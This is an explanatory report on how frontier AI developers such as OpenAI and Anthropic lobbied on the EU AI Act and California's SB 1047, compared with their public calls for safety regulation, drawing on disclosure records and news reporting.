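# What frontier AI companies lobbied for, compared with what they said about safety

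## How lobbying is recorded and how to compare it with public statements

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, leaders of several of these companies have warned that AI could do catastrophic harm and have asked governments to regulate it. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In *Generative Influence*, a study for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) discuss that statement alongside a count of lobbyists, which found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists in the United States now work on AI. According to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026),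 that meant 3,570 people in 2025, overwhelmingly representing corporate interests.

Critics make two accusations against the companies. The first is that they issue warnings to win support for licences, audits and paperwork that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. The second is that they call for regulation in general but quietly fight each particular regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, took the second view in the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published in October 2026: "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability." The article adds that company stances vary and that some favour more oversight. Both accusations could be true of the same company, about different requests. Which one fits matters because lawmakers rely on these companies for technical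 advice and have to decide how far to trust it.

### What US federal law makes companies disclose

The main American record of lobbying comes from reports required by the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. The act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Disclosure of Lobbying Activities* (2021), requires a company with in-house lobbyists to report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. The company must estimate its total lobbying spending, list the issues its lobbyists raised (with bill numbers where practicable), name those lobbyists, and identify the chambers of Congress and federal agencies they contacted. It does not have to state its position on any issue or bill.

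Lobbying filings can vary widely in detail. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), covering the last quarter of 2025, puts spending at $890,000 and lists the subjects as artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy. It names no bill. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026), for the second quarter of 2026, names twelve numbered bills, the annual defence authorisation bill and a federal rule on AI exports, among other things. Its seven lobbyists contacted both chambers, the White House and the Commerce and Treasury departments. Anthropic's report shows much more clearly which issues the company was following, but little more about what it wanted. The entry for the Chip Security Act, for example, gives only the bill's number, its title and the phrase "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence".

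Context can sometimes show what position a company took on an issue listed in its filing. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) connected three items on Anthropic's list for the first quarter of 2026 (procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy") to the company's dispute with the Pentagon, in which Anthropic's position was already public. If a company has never discussed a bill in public, a reader can't tell from the filing what position it took.

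The congressional officers who receive the reports say in the Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) that a bill number alone is inadequate, because a long bill may contain many unrelated provisions and the public should be able to tell which one interested the client. But a company could name the exact clause it lobbied on and still not reveal whether it wanted the clause kept or removed.

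The dollar totals also need care. A company's total includes staff time and overhead for lobbying, the fees of outside lobbying firms, and the part of its trade-association dues that pays for lobbying. The outside firms report the same fees in their own filings, so adding their income to the company's total counts that money twice. A company that uses the Act's own definitions, known as Method A, leaves out the cost of placing advertisements that urge citizens to contact their representatives. Training slides from the Public Affairs Council (2026) also list campaigning on X, Facebook and TikTok as exempt under Method A. Companies may choose tax-law definitions instead, but must then include state and grassroots lobbying. Two companies doing identical work could therefore report different sums. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* points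 out that filers don't have to split the total by subject. A single figure can cover work on data centres, copyright and safety legislation.

Some people who lobby for a company are never named in its filings. The Act defines a lobbyist as someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and whose lobbying takes up at least 20% of the time they spend working for that client over a three-month period. Few chief executives would meet that test. If one flies to Washington to lobby officials, the company must include the fare and part of their salary in its total, but it does not list the executive. Advice can go unreported altogether. Bloomberg Government gives the example of TurbineOne, an AI defence company that works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners on its messaging. Forbes Tate isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so nobody discloses the fees.

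The Act also does not count testimony to Congress, speeches, published articles or written comments in public proceedings as lobbying contacts. Researchers can usually find these anyway, because they are public. It also exempts written answers to an official's request for specific information, which may never become public. For example, a congressional aide can ask a company for facts that bear on a draft bill. The cost of the reply still counts toward the company's lobbying total if the reply supports other lobbying. When the law does require a report, the report does not have to include what the company said to officials.

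The reports that companies file are reasonably accurate on the points that get checked. The Government Accountability Office, which audits compliance for Congress, sampled 101 quarterly reports for its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) and estimated that lobbyists could document the income or expenses in 94% of them. About 22% may have failed to properly disclose a lobbyist's earlier government job. But the law does not require the auditors to look for people who never registered, or to check that a report covers all the lobbying that took place. *Which bills are lobbied?* (2020) trained a model to recognise bills that attract lobbying, then ran it on bills with no lobbying on record. Among recent bills of that kind, the model gave almost 10% a better than 90% chance of having attracted some. This shows only that those bills resemble lobbied ones, and late filing might explain part of the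 result, but it is a reason not to treat an empty record as proof that nobody lobbied.

### State, European and unofficial records

Several states require lobbyists to report their positions on bills. Colorado makes professional lobbyists report each client's position on each bill, with dates, and the form in the Colorado Secretary of State's *Legislative Positions* allows up to five changes of position a month. Montana, Nebraska and Wisconsin also require lobbyists to report positions, according to Reinvent Albany's *NY Should Report Lobbyists' Positions on Bills, Like Other States* (2026). New York does not, though a bill there would require them to choose one of four positions: support, support with proposed amendments, oppose, or oppose unless the proposed amendments are made.

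California matters most among the states because most of the frontier developers started there. Lobbyists, lobbying firms and the companies that employ them each file quarterly, on forms set out in *Quarterly Disclosure Reports*, a manual chapter from the state's Fair Political Practices Commission. The California Government Code requires employers to report the total they paid to each lobbying firm. Since 2016 they have also had to itemise other payments to influence policy by recipient once these pass $2,500 in a quarter, as the law firm Nossaman's *Spotlight on Lobbyist Employers* explains. These filings are useful for tracking spending, but companies' positions are easier to find in the letters they send to a bill's author or to the committee considering it, whose staff list supporters and opponents in a published analysis. Some letters take the formal position "support if amended", which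 means the writer does not support the bill now but would if the author made specified changes. Such letters are about the best evidence available because they tie a company to a particular text on a particular date, often with replacement wording attached, though they do not show what its lobbyists said in private.

In Brussels the equivalent is the Transparency Register, a public database of organisations that try to influence EU law. The register's *Guidelines* date the present system to July 2021. An organisation has to register only if it wants certain kinds of access, such as meetings with senior decision-makers, a rule the register's secretariat calls "conditionality" in slides for the Public Affairs Council (2025). According to the website Pulse-Z, members of the European Parliament, commissioners and officials must publish their scheduled meetings with interest groups. An outsider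 can therefore often learn that a company met a commissioner's staff about the AI Act, but much less often what it asked for.

Lobby groups' policy positions are hard to find, even in the documents the groups choose to publish. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) collected published PDFs from lobby groups and estimated that only about a quarter contained any policy position. Its software for identifying position papers was right 95% of the time when it flagged one, but it found only 39% of the position papers in the collection.

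Freedom-of-information requests can uncover correspondence that doesn't appear in any register. The US Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies but not Congress, so a company's emails to the Commerce Department may be released, with redactions, while its emails to a senator's office can't be obtained this way. EU rules cover the Parliament and the Council as well as the Commission, and journalists used such a request to obtain OpenAI's private paper on the AI Act. Leaks can reveal even more, sometimes including draft bills that a company never meant to publish, but they are the hardest records to evaluate. Somebody chose what to leak, and an outsider may have no way to tell whether the company's leadership had approved a draft or later sent something different.

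Election spending is reported separately from lobbying. Super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, must disclose their donors to the Federal Election Commission. Advocacy groups organised as non-profits usually do not have to disclose theirs. Registered lobbyists and their employers also report certain political gifts to Congress twice a year, but the rules are loose. According to Campaign for Accountability's *Watchdog Calls on Congress to Clarify Lobbying Disclosure Rules*, some companies declared their donations to a group with ties to President Trump while others left theirs out. At best, these records show which candidates a donor prefers. They do not show which provision of a bill the donor had in mind, because candidates hold views on many issues.

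### Companies, associations and executives

Political donations linked to an AI company can come from the company itself, its employees or its executives. Anthropic gave $20 million of corporate money to Public First, a group backing candidates who favour AI safety rules, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Its political action committee, AnthroPAC, is funded by voluntary employee contributions of up to $5,000 a year each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, and are among the biggest funders of Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours lighter regulation of AI. These personal gifts don't establish OpenAI's position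 on a given bill, but they are still relevant because Greg Brockman helps run the company.

Trade associations also make it harder to tell what a company lobbied for. When an association hires lobbyists, the Lobbying Disclosure Act treats the association, not its members, as the client. A member company's share of the lobbying bill goes into its own total, but the letter to Congress carries the association's name. The filings should normally name members that pay more than $5,000 in a quarter towards the lobbying and help to direct it, but the association can often list its members on its website instead. A company that only pays dues might dislike the association's position, or might be happy for someone else to voice it. An association's letter is decent evidence of a member's position when the member helped to direct the campaign or made the same argument itself. The comparison should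 also count any public dissent by a member.

### Four questions to ask of each episode

Because the records are so patchy, it helps to ask the same four questions about every company in every case: what it said publicly, what it asked for, who would be worse off if it succeeded, and what happened.

Comparing a company's public statements with its lobbying requests depends on the exact words and dates of both. "We support regulation" is compatible with almost any request, whereas "governments should license models above this level of capability" can be checked against a letter about a licensing bill. The comparison also covers how a rule would affect the company, its rivals and the public, who carry the risk if the rule fails. If the bill changed, it is often useful to record whether the company got its amendments and whether it then supported the bill. A bill's defeat doesn't show that the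 company caused it.

Lobbying requests come in three main types. A company may request an entrenching rule, which costs an established company less than it costs its present or future rivals. It may request a constraining rule, which makes the company do, disclose or refrain from something it would otherwise decide for itself. Or it may make a deregulatory request, which asks government to remove, narrow, delay or block a rule. One company may make all three types of request in the same year, and a single request may fit more than one type.

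This example uses an invented rule that requires every AI developer to test its models for dangerous abilities and publish the results, at a fixed cost of $5 million a year. The cost is a smaller share of revenue for companies with higher revenue. The last column shows the effect of exempting companies with revenue below $500 million.

| Yearly revenue | Burden, no exemption | Burden, with exemption |
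|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | none |
| $499 million | 1% | none |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without the exemption, the small company carries a thousand times the burden of the large one. The exemption removes that burden completely, but it doesn't help a company that has just crossed the threshold, which still carries a hundred times the large company's burden. A company that grows from $499 million to $500 million in revenue gains $1 million and takes on $5 million in costs. An exemption can therefore give small companies real relief and still leave a rule that protects the largest company from its nearest challengers. What the threshold measures also matters. If it were based on the computing power used to train a model, a new company with tiny revenue and one enormous model would not be exempt.

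The same rule could also constrain the larger company, which has $50 billion in revenue, if it banned the release of any model that failed the test. Suppose the company had to hold back for a year a product that would have earned 2% of its revenue. It would lose $1 billion in sales, 200 times the price of the testing. The testing requirement would still entrench the company, but the release ban would constrain it. If the company lobbied to keep the testing and drop the ban, it could truthfully say that it supported regulation. Who pays therefore has to be worked out separately for each provision.

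### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Much AI lobbying is about whether the federal government or the states should make the rules. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can choose how much state law to displace. This is called preemption, and Sludge describes an aggressive industry push for it in Congress. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states go further, as with the federal minimum wage, which many states exceed. A federal ceiling forbids states to go further, and it can do so even where there is little federal regulation. Since 1978, federal law has barred states from regulating airline fares, though the federal government has largely stopped regulating them itself.

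Suppose Congress required frontier developers to publish their safety plans, and a state also required an audit by an outside body. If the federal law is a floor, developers must do both, but if it is a ceiling, the state's audit requirement no longer applies. A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing AI laws for a fixed number of years. It is in effect a ceiling, but it can exist without any federal rule on AI safety.

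A company's request for "one national standard" doesn't show whether it wants stricter or looser regulation. If it wants a federal floor, which states could exceed, it is asking for a constraining rule. If it wants a ceiling, which states could not exceed, the effect depends on what the federal rule requires and which state rules it would override. A demanding ceiling might bind developers more tightly than any state does today, while a weak one is mainly a deregulatory request, even if the bill has "safety" in its title. Companies have a legitimate argument for uniformity, since complying with fifty different laws is expensive and hardest on small developers, but that argument has no bearing on how strict the rules should be.

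### Why motive is hard to establish

None of this shows why a company asked for something. A company might well ask for licensing because it fears its own technology or because it wants an advantage over competitors. The request is about equally likely in both cases, so it is almost no evidence for either motive. A company's safety researchers and lobbyists may also back the same letter for different reasons.

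Some evidence does change the ratio, such as a company backing a rule that would hurt it more than its rivals, or continuing to back a bill after losing the exemption it wanted. But the position has to actually hurt the company. A developer that already publishes its safety tests gives up little by supporting a law that makes everyone publish theirs, and the law creates a new expense for competitors who don't. Even a position that does hurt the company may earn it goodwill with customers, recruits or regulators.

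Differences between what a company requests in private and in public are also informative, especially when it praises a requirement in public and asks officials to delete it in private. A fair comparison uses statements about the same provision made at about the same time, because a company can want regulation and sincerely think a particular clause unworkable, and bills change from week to week. If the difference remains after those checks, it is strong evidence that the public position was incomplete. It is weaker evidence of the reason, which might be commercial or might be a real objection that the company did not want to defend publicly. Internal messages in which executives explain their choice to one another would be better evidence of the reason, but they seldom become public except through lawsuits and leaks.

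## OpenAI's call for licences and its requests on the EU AI Act, from 2022

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. Five weeks later TIME magazine published documents in which OpenAI had asked European officials to lighten parts of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The two positions concerned different rules, and partly different models, so this is not a plain case of a company asking for regulation in public and resisting it in private.

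### Altman's licensing proposal

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Altman proposed three. A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Each model would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Independent experts would audit whether models met the standards.

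Altman (2023) was more tentative in his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, which suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold. An agency can refuse a licence, whereas a register might only show it who is building what. Altman also asked for internal and external testing before release, publication of the results, and international cooperation on licensing.

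Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold should lie. Altman gave no figures, but replied that the easiest measure was the computing power that goes into a model and that he would prefer a list of abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents.

He was clearer that the rules should not slow down start-ups, independent researchers or open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use and modify. He wanted the pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. Smaller developers would still have to follow some rules, because a smaller model can also do great harm.

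Altman's licensing proposal would also have exempted existing models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that a licensing scheme could cover so vast a technology. Altman answered that he wanted licences for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people), not for what existing models could do. This limit was easy to miss because, earlier in the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham had asked whether the tools OpenAI was creating should need a licence, and Altman had simply agreed.

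The charge that licences would protect OpenAI came up at the same hearing. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and a critic of the industry, warned of rules so burdensome that they would "keep out the little players". He wanted an agency and safety reviews himself, so he was objecting only to badly designed licences, and he told the senators that Altman's fears seemed sincere. Senator Josh Hawley said that federal agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they oversee, and he preferred to let injured people sue.

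Altman had raised the same danger moments before Marcus did, when he warned against burdens that OpenAI could handle and a smaller company could not. His threshold would protect hobbyists, academics and most start-ups, but not a well-funded newcomer such as xAI, which Elon Musk launched two months after the hearing. xAI would have needed a licence to catch up with rivals that had built their businesses without one. When Senator Cory Booker asked about the concentration of the industry, Altman said that only a small number of companies would be able to build the most advanced models. He saw dangers in that, but also a benefit, since there would be fewer companies to watch. This is a real safety argument, but a market with so few companies would also suit OpenAI.

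The licence would have constrained OpenAI as well as entrenching it. OpenAI's own next models would probably have been among the first to need one, and an agency that could refuse them would have had more power over the company than any American regulator had in 2023. But Altman was answering questions, not commenting on a bill, so OpenAI gave up little by making the proposal and did not commit itself to any particular text. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, for a hearing about American competitiveness in AI, Fortune (2025) described his testimony as "worlds away" from that of 2023. By then OpenAI had also opposed a state safety bill in California.

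### How the draft AI Act sorted systems by risk

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft divided AI systems into four groups. It banned the most harmful practices. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, an official summary of the Parliament's position, gives the example of systems that use subliminal techniques to distort a person's behaviour. The second group, high-risk systems, consisted largely of uses listed in Annex III of the law, such as selecting job applicants and assessing students. For the third group, Article 52 required only disclosure that the system was artificial, so that people would know when they were talking to a machine. The draft placed almost no new duties on all other systems.

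For a developer, the most important distinction was whether a system counted as high-risk. According to Rocking Robots, a technology news site, the label brought duties on risk management, transparency and data governance. Providers also had to keep records that made the system's behaviour traceable, and to design it so that people could oversee it. Before selling the system, they had to show that they had met these requirements through a "conformity assessment", which they had to repeat after any "substantial modification". For most uses in Annex III, providers could carry out the assessment themselves, so the label meant a lot of work and legal exposure but not usually a wait for an official's permission.

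This scheme assumed that each system had a specific purpose. Lee and Chaudhry point out in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models* that the 2021 proposal had almost nothing on general-purpose AI, which few people outside the field had then heard of. GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, could summarise a novel or rank job applicants. If a recruitment firm built a screening tool on GPT-3, the tool was plainly high-risk, but it was unclear whether GPT-3 was too. Treating the model as high-risk would make OpenAI responsible for meeting the duties for all its customers, including those who only wanted summaries. Excluding it would make the recruitment firm, perhaps a small one, responsible for a model it had not built and could not inspect.

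### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents that TIME obtained from the Commission through freedom-of-information requests. The earliest is the Commission's record of a June 2022 meeting in Brussels, where three OpenAI employees met its officials for the first time. The employees worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. A Commission source told Perrigo that they never explained what good regulation would look like.

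In September, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper explaining its position. OpenAI began by praising the Act and accepting that AI needs oversight "beyond industry alone". It then asked for changes on five subjects and drafted replacement wording for two of them, the exemption for general-purpose systems and the high-risk entries for education and employment.

The longest argument concerned an exemption in a draft that the Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate, was working on. A provider of a general-purpose system could avoid the new duties if its instructions ruled out every high-risk use, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this rewarded providers for not studying misuse, because those that studied it would find reasons to expect it and lose the exemption. OpenAI wanted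 to delete the clause and exempt any provider that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable steps against it.

The objection was a good one, but the replacement named nobody to check the provider's assessments and described roughly what OpenAI said it was already doing. It also favoured companies that offer their models through an online interface, as OpenAI did, because they can screen customers and cut off abusers. A developer that publishes its model for download has fewer means of "reasonable mitigation". OpenAI does not seem to have won this point. The Council's negotiating position of December 2022 kept the misuse clause, and the Parliament took an entirely different approach.

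OpenAI had more success with generated content. The European Parliament's *Draft Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2022), from the two committees in charge of the Act, proposed adding to the high-risk list systems that produce text a reader could mistake for human writing, or realistic fake audio and video of people. Producing such text was much of what GPT-3 was for. OpenAI warned that the clause could "inadvertently" make GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E high-risk, and asked legislators to rely instead on the transparency rules in Article 52, strengthened if necessary with measures such as watermarks. The text Parliament adopted in June 2023 left the clause out, as Perrigo reported. It also required providers of generative models to follow part of Article 52, which is close to what OpenAI had suggested.

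OpenAI also asked for safety improvements to be exempt from new conformity assessments if the provider did not reasonably expect them to harm anyone's health, safety or rights. If harm came to light later, the provider would withdraw the change and go through the assessment. OpenAI changed its systems frequently after release and feared that each change might count as a substantial modification and trigger a new assessment. It gave the example of hate speech, which changes as new social movements appear, so safeguards have to change quickly too. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the reassessment requirement might not apply to it directly, since it mainly sold general-purpose systems, but said the requirement could slow down high-risk applications built on them.

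The version of the Act that the European Parliament adopted partly matched OpenAI's request. Under that version, a change was substantial only if the provider had not foreseen or planned it in the initial risk assessment and it affected the system's compliance or intended purpose. A scheduled safety update would therefore not need a new assessment. An urgent fix for an unforeseen problem might need one, and that was closer to the case OpenAI had described.

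OpenAI also wanted narrower entries for employment and education. The draft listed systems for recruitment, including "advertising vacancies", and systems for assessing students. One of OpenAI's customers used GPT-3 to help people write job descriptions, and test writers might use it to draft exam questions. OpenAI argued that neither use belonged on the list, because a person reviewed the result and nobody's job or grade depended directly on the software. It agreed that a system should count as high-risk if an employer used it as a primary input to a hiring decision.

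OpenAI's replacement wording was narrower. On employment, it covered systems "intended to make" decisions about a person's suitability, so the seller of a tool that only ranked applicants could argue that the recruiter made the decision. The Parliament added a condition that a listed use was high-risk only if it posed a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, though it did not simply adopt OpenAI's wording. Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, told Perrigo that a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The final Act contains a similar exemption for systems that do not materially influence a decision.

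Lastly, OpenAI supported other organisations' calls for a quick way to add new high-risk uses to the list, and it welcomed a proposal from the Council's Czech presidency to let the Commission remove old ones. The final Act allows both. Adding uses faster was one of the few things in the paper that could have increased the duties on OpenAI and its customers.

### Whether the requests changed the law

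After reading the white paper, Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." That is fair on generated content and mostly fair on employment and education, but only half true of safety updates and not true of the misuse clause. Even where the Act's text matched a request, that does not show that OpenAI caused the match.

OpenAI's white paper may not have influenced the Parliament's June 2023 text. OpenAI sent the paper to the Commission and the Council. It may also have reached the Parliament's negotiators, or OpenAI may have made the same points to them directly, but none of the documents Perrigo describes shows a legislator adopting its wording. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on large AI providers. Both argued that the strictest rules should apply to the company that puts an AI system to a high-risk use,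 not the company that builds a general-purpose one, so legislators would have heard the central argument even if OpenAI had never lobbied in Brussels.

ChatGPT's popularity took EU legislators by surprise in 2023, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). By April of that year, a negotiating draft, the *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), referred to "foundation models", the Parliament's term for models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Once these models had their own rules, there was less need to classify them as high-risk. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported putting them in a separate category.

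The new rules were no gift to the company. Perrigo called them a "smaller handful" of requirements than the high-risk ones, but the European Parliament text contains a fairly long list. A provider would have to:

- reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and document those that remained
- test the model extensively, with independent experts taking part
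- check its training data for bias
- register the model in an EU database and keep its technical documentation for ten years
- for generative models, guard against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training

These duties also applied to open-source foundation models, although Altman had just told the Senate that he didn't want to slow open-source work down. The Parliament also went against the large providers over who should carry the burden of compliance. A company whose foundation model was built directly into a high-risk system would have to give the firm selling that system the documentation and technical help it needed to comply. A start-up could disregard unfair contract terms imposed by a larger supplier. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) records that the Parliament also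 raised the maximum fines over the same period. These changes suggest that the Parliament was not merely doing what the industry asked.

OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for the paper, that it commented on the draft as it then stood, and that the Act had "evolved substantially" since. All of this may be true, and an invitation makes the paper look less like a campaign, but OpenAI still chose what to ask for.

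Altman was more combative in person. In London in May 2023, the same month as his Senate testimony, he told reporters that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act and that OpenAI could stop operating in Europe if it could not comply. He soon took the warning back and said the company had no plans to leave. He made the remark openly, although it is sometimes cited as an example of hidden lobbying. It shows that in the month when he was most publicly in favour of regulation, he thought the most advanced regulation on offer went too far.

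### Whether the two positions conflict

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. It wrote the white paper eight months before the hearing and two months before ChatGPT came out. The paper discussed GPT-3, which few people would now call dangerous, while Altman wanted licences for future systems that might be. It is consistent to believe that a future model able to help design a biological weapon should need a licence, and that a program which helps to write job advertisements should not have to meet the same standards as one that rejects applicants. A licence of the sort Altman described would also depend on what a model can do, whereas Annex III mostly depends on what people use it for.

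Altman's dislike of slow approvals is also consistent with what he said about safety. According to the Commission's record of a meeting on 31 March 2023, OpenAI stressed the importance of "learning by operating", its phrase for releasing models and adjusting them in response to use. Altman told the senators that this practice helped find problems while systems were still weak. At the March meeting, OpenAI also told officials that it could instruct its AI to refuse requests for information on dangerous substances. Perrigo pointed out that users could get round such refusals with the right prompts.

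The defence is incomplete, though, because OpenAI's requests in 2022 were not confined to GPT-3. The exemption it drafted would have covered any general-purpose system whose provider met the three conditions, however powerful the system became. OpenAI could easily have proposed a level of capability above which the exemption would end, but it did not. It also did not suggest separate, stricter rules for the most capable models, although it told officials that AI's capabilities would keep advancing and that new high-risk uses would emerge.

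The two proposals also treated outside checks differently. Altman told the Senate that independent experts should audit models, rather than leaving the judgment to the company or the agency. In Brussels, OpenAI asked for an exemption based on its own periodic assessments. Leufer summed up the white paper as "trust us to self-regulate", which is a fair description of the exemption but too harsh on the requests about job descriptions and exam questions.

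OpenAI may have changed its mind between September 2022 and May 2023, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have been good reasons to do so. If so, Altman could have told the senators that his company had recently asked Europe for lighter rules and explained why its view had changed. This would have helped them, because they were considering whether the United States should follow the EU's approach. His account of OpenAI's attitude to regulation was incomplete, though nothing in the documents shows that he was insincere about licences. The white paper consists mostly of requests for lighter rules, some of them well argued.

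### The final Act and the code of practice

The Act entered into force in August 2024. It kept the Parliament's idea of separate rules for large models, which it calls general-purpose AI models. Every provider of such a model must document it, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. OpenAI now publishes these summaries for its models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must notify the Commission when a model meets this condition, and they may submit evidence that it doesn't belong in the category, according to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act Obligations on General Purpose AI Model Providers*.

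The Act's final rules broadly resemble what Altman described to the Senate more closely than what OpenAI requested in 2022. The heaviest duties fall on the few most capable models, which are identified by the amount of computing used, the test he had called the easiest. The main difference is that a provider has to notify the Commission but doesn't need to wait for a licence. The American companies were not solely responsible for the result. Late in 2023 the French, German and Italian governments pressed for self-regulation of these models, partly out of concern for European developers such as Mistral.

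OpenAI's public tone has varied since then. Its *A Primer on the EU AI Act*, written shortly before the law took effect, committed the company to complying and said that the law's goal matched OpenAI's own mission. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations* reported that in 2025 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called on EU policymakers to "reset and rethink their current approach to regulating AI". OpenAI wanted to keep the rules that helped AI to grow in Europe and revise the others. A company can support a law's goal and still want to change its rules, but the primer would not have led readers to expect this request.

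The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they are complying. Independent experts drafted the code over several rounds. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* applied its copyright section to all general-purpose models, and its safety and security section only to those with systemic risk. The drafters said that stakeholder feedback had led to "substantial changes", and that they would take more through a survey, working-group meetings and workshops for providers. The workshops gave the companies that the code would bind a separate way to comment. Without each company's comments on each draft, it's impossible to say which changes any of them obtained.

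The final code appeared in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, though Google complained that the Act and the code risked slowing down AI in Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an over-reach. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act.

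Signing the code is weaker evidence that a company is willing to accept constraints than it may seem. The Act binds companies whether or not they sign, and signing gives them a simpler way to prove compliance. Some signatories were already doing much of what the code covers. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes the company as having "contributed to and endorsed" the code, and presents the code as building on OpenAI's own testing and on a risk framework in use since 2023. For a company in that position, signing adds only some cost and outside scrutiny. OpenAI later proposed that following the EU code should count as compliance with American state laws, which gave its signature a further use.

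xAI's choice is harder to explain as self-interest of that kind. As a newcomer it had less of a safety programme to build on, yet it accepted the safety chapter and rejected the one about copyright. Meta's position was at least easy to read: it opposed the code in public and acted accordingly.

### Delaying the Act

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply a year later, and a campaign to postpone them began in the summer of 2025. More than forty European companies asked the Commission to "stop the clock". CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, also called for a pause. Kaplan said that Meta shared the European companies' concerns, so the association's position is good evidence of Meta's. The evidence on Google is weaker, because it warned that the law might slow Europe down, which is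 not a request for delay. Anthropic and xAI did not ask for a delay when they announced their decisions on the code.

The Commission at first refused to move the dates, but in November 2025 it proposed amendments that would postpone the high-risk duties, by up to sixteen months for the uses in Annex III. The proposal went to the European Parliament committees on the internal market and civil liberties, which had also led the work on the original Act.

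In a policy paper published that January, OpenAI (2026) called the eased timelines "welcome" and said it had been the first American developer to sign the code. Welcoming a delay that the Commission had already proposed is milder than campaigning for one, but it still supports later rules. The direct benefit to OpenAI was limited. Postponing the high-risk duties mainly helps firms that sell AI for purposes such as recruitment and education, including some OpenAI customers, and the proposal did not suspend the safety duties on OpenAI's most capable models.

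In July 2026 OpenAI asked for European rules that were "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based", a description that would fit both the current Act and a much weaker version of it.

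## The fight over California's SB 1047, 2024

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests before the most powerful models were released, as well as independent audits. Altman had asked the US Senate for both a year earlier, along with a licence requirement, which the bill left out. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked legislators to loosen it and got roughly half of what it wanted. It then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill would probably do more good than harm, but Newsom vetoed it.

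### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. One of its three sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Wiener revised the bill several times, and both houses passed the final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), at the end of August.

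The bill applied only to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, if that much computing would have cost more than $100 million at market prices. The computing threshold was ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A company could also become responsible for a covered model by fine-tuning (further training) someone else's, if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. In a June analysis of an earlier version, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) said the bill was aimed at models so advanced that none were yet known to exist.

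A developer's duties came in three stages:

1. Before training a covered model, it had to protect the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could promptly shut the model down, and write a "safety and security protocol". This document set out how the developer would test for dangers, what safeguards it would use and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish the protocol, with trade secrets and sensitive details removed, and show the full version to the state attorney general on request.
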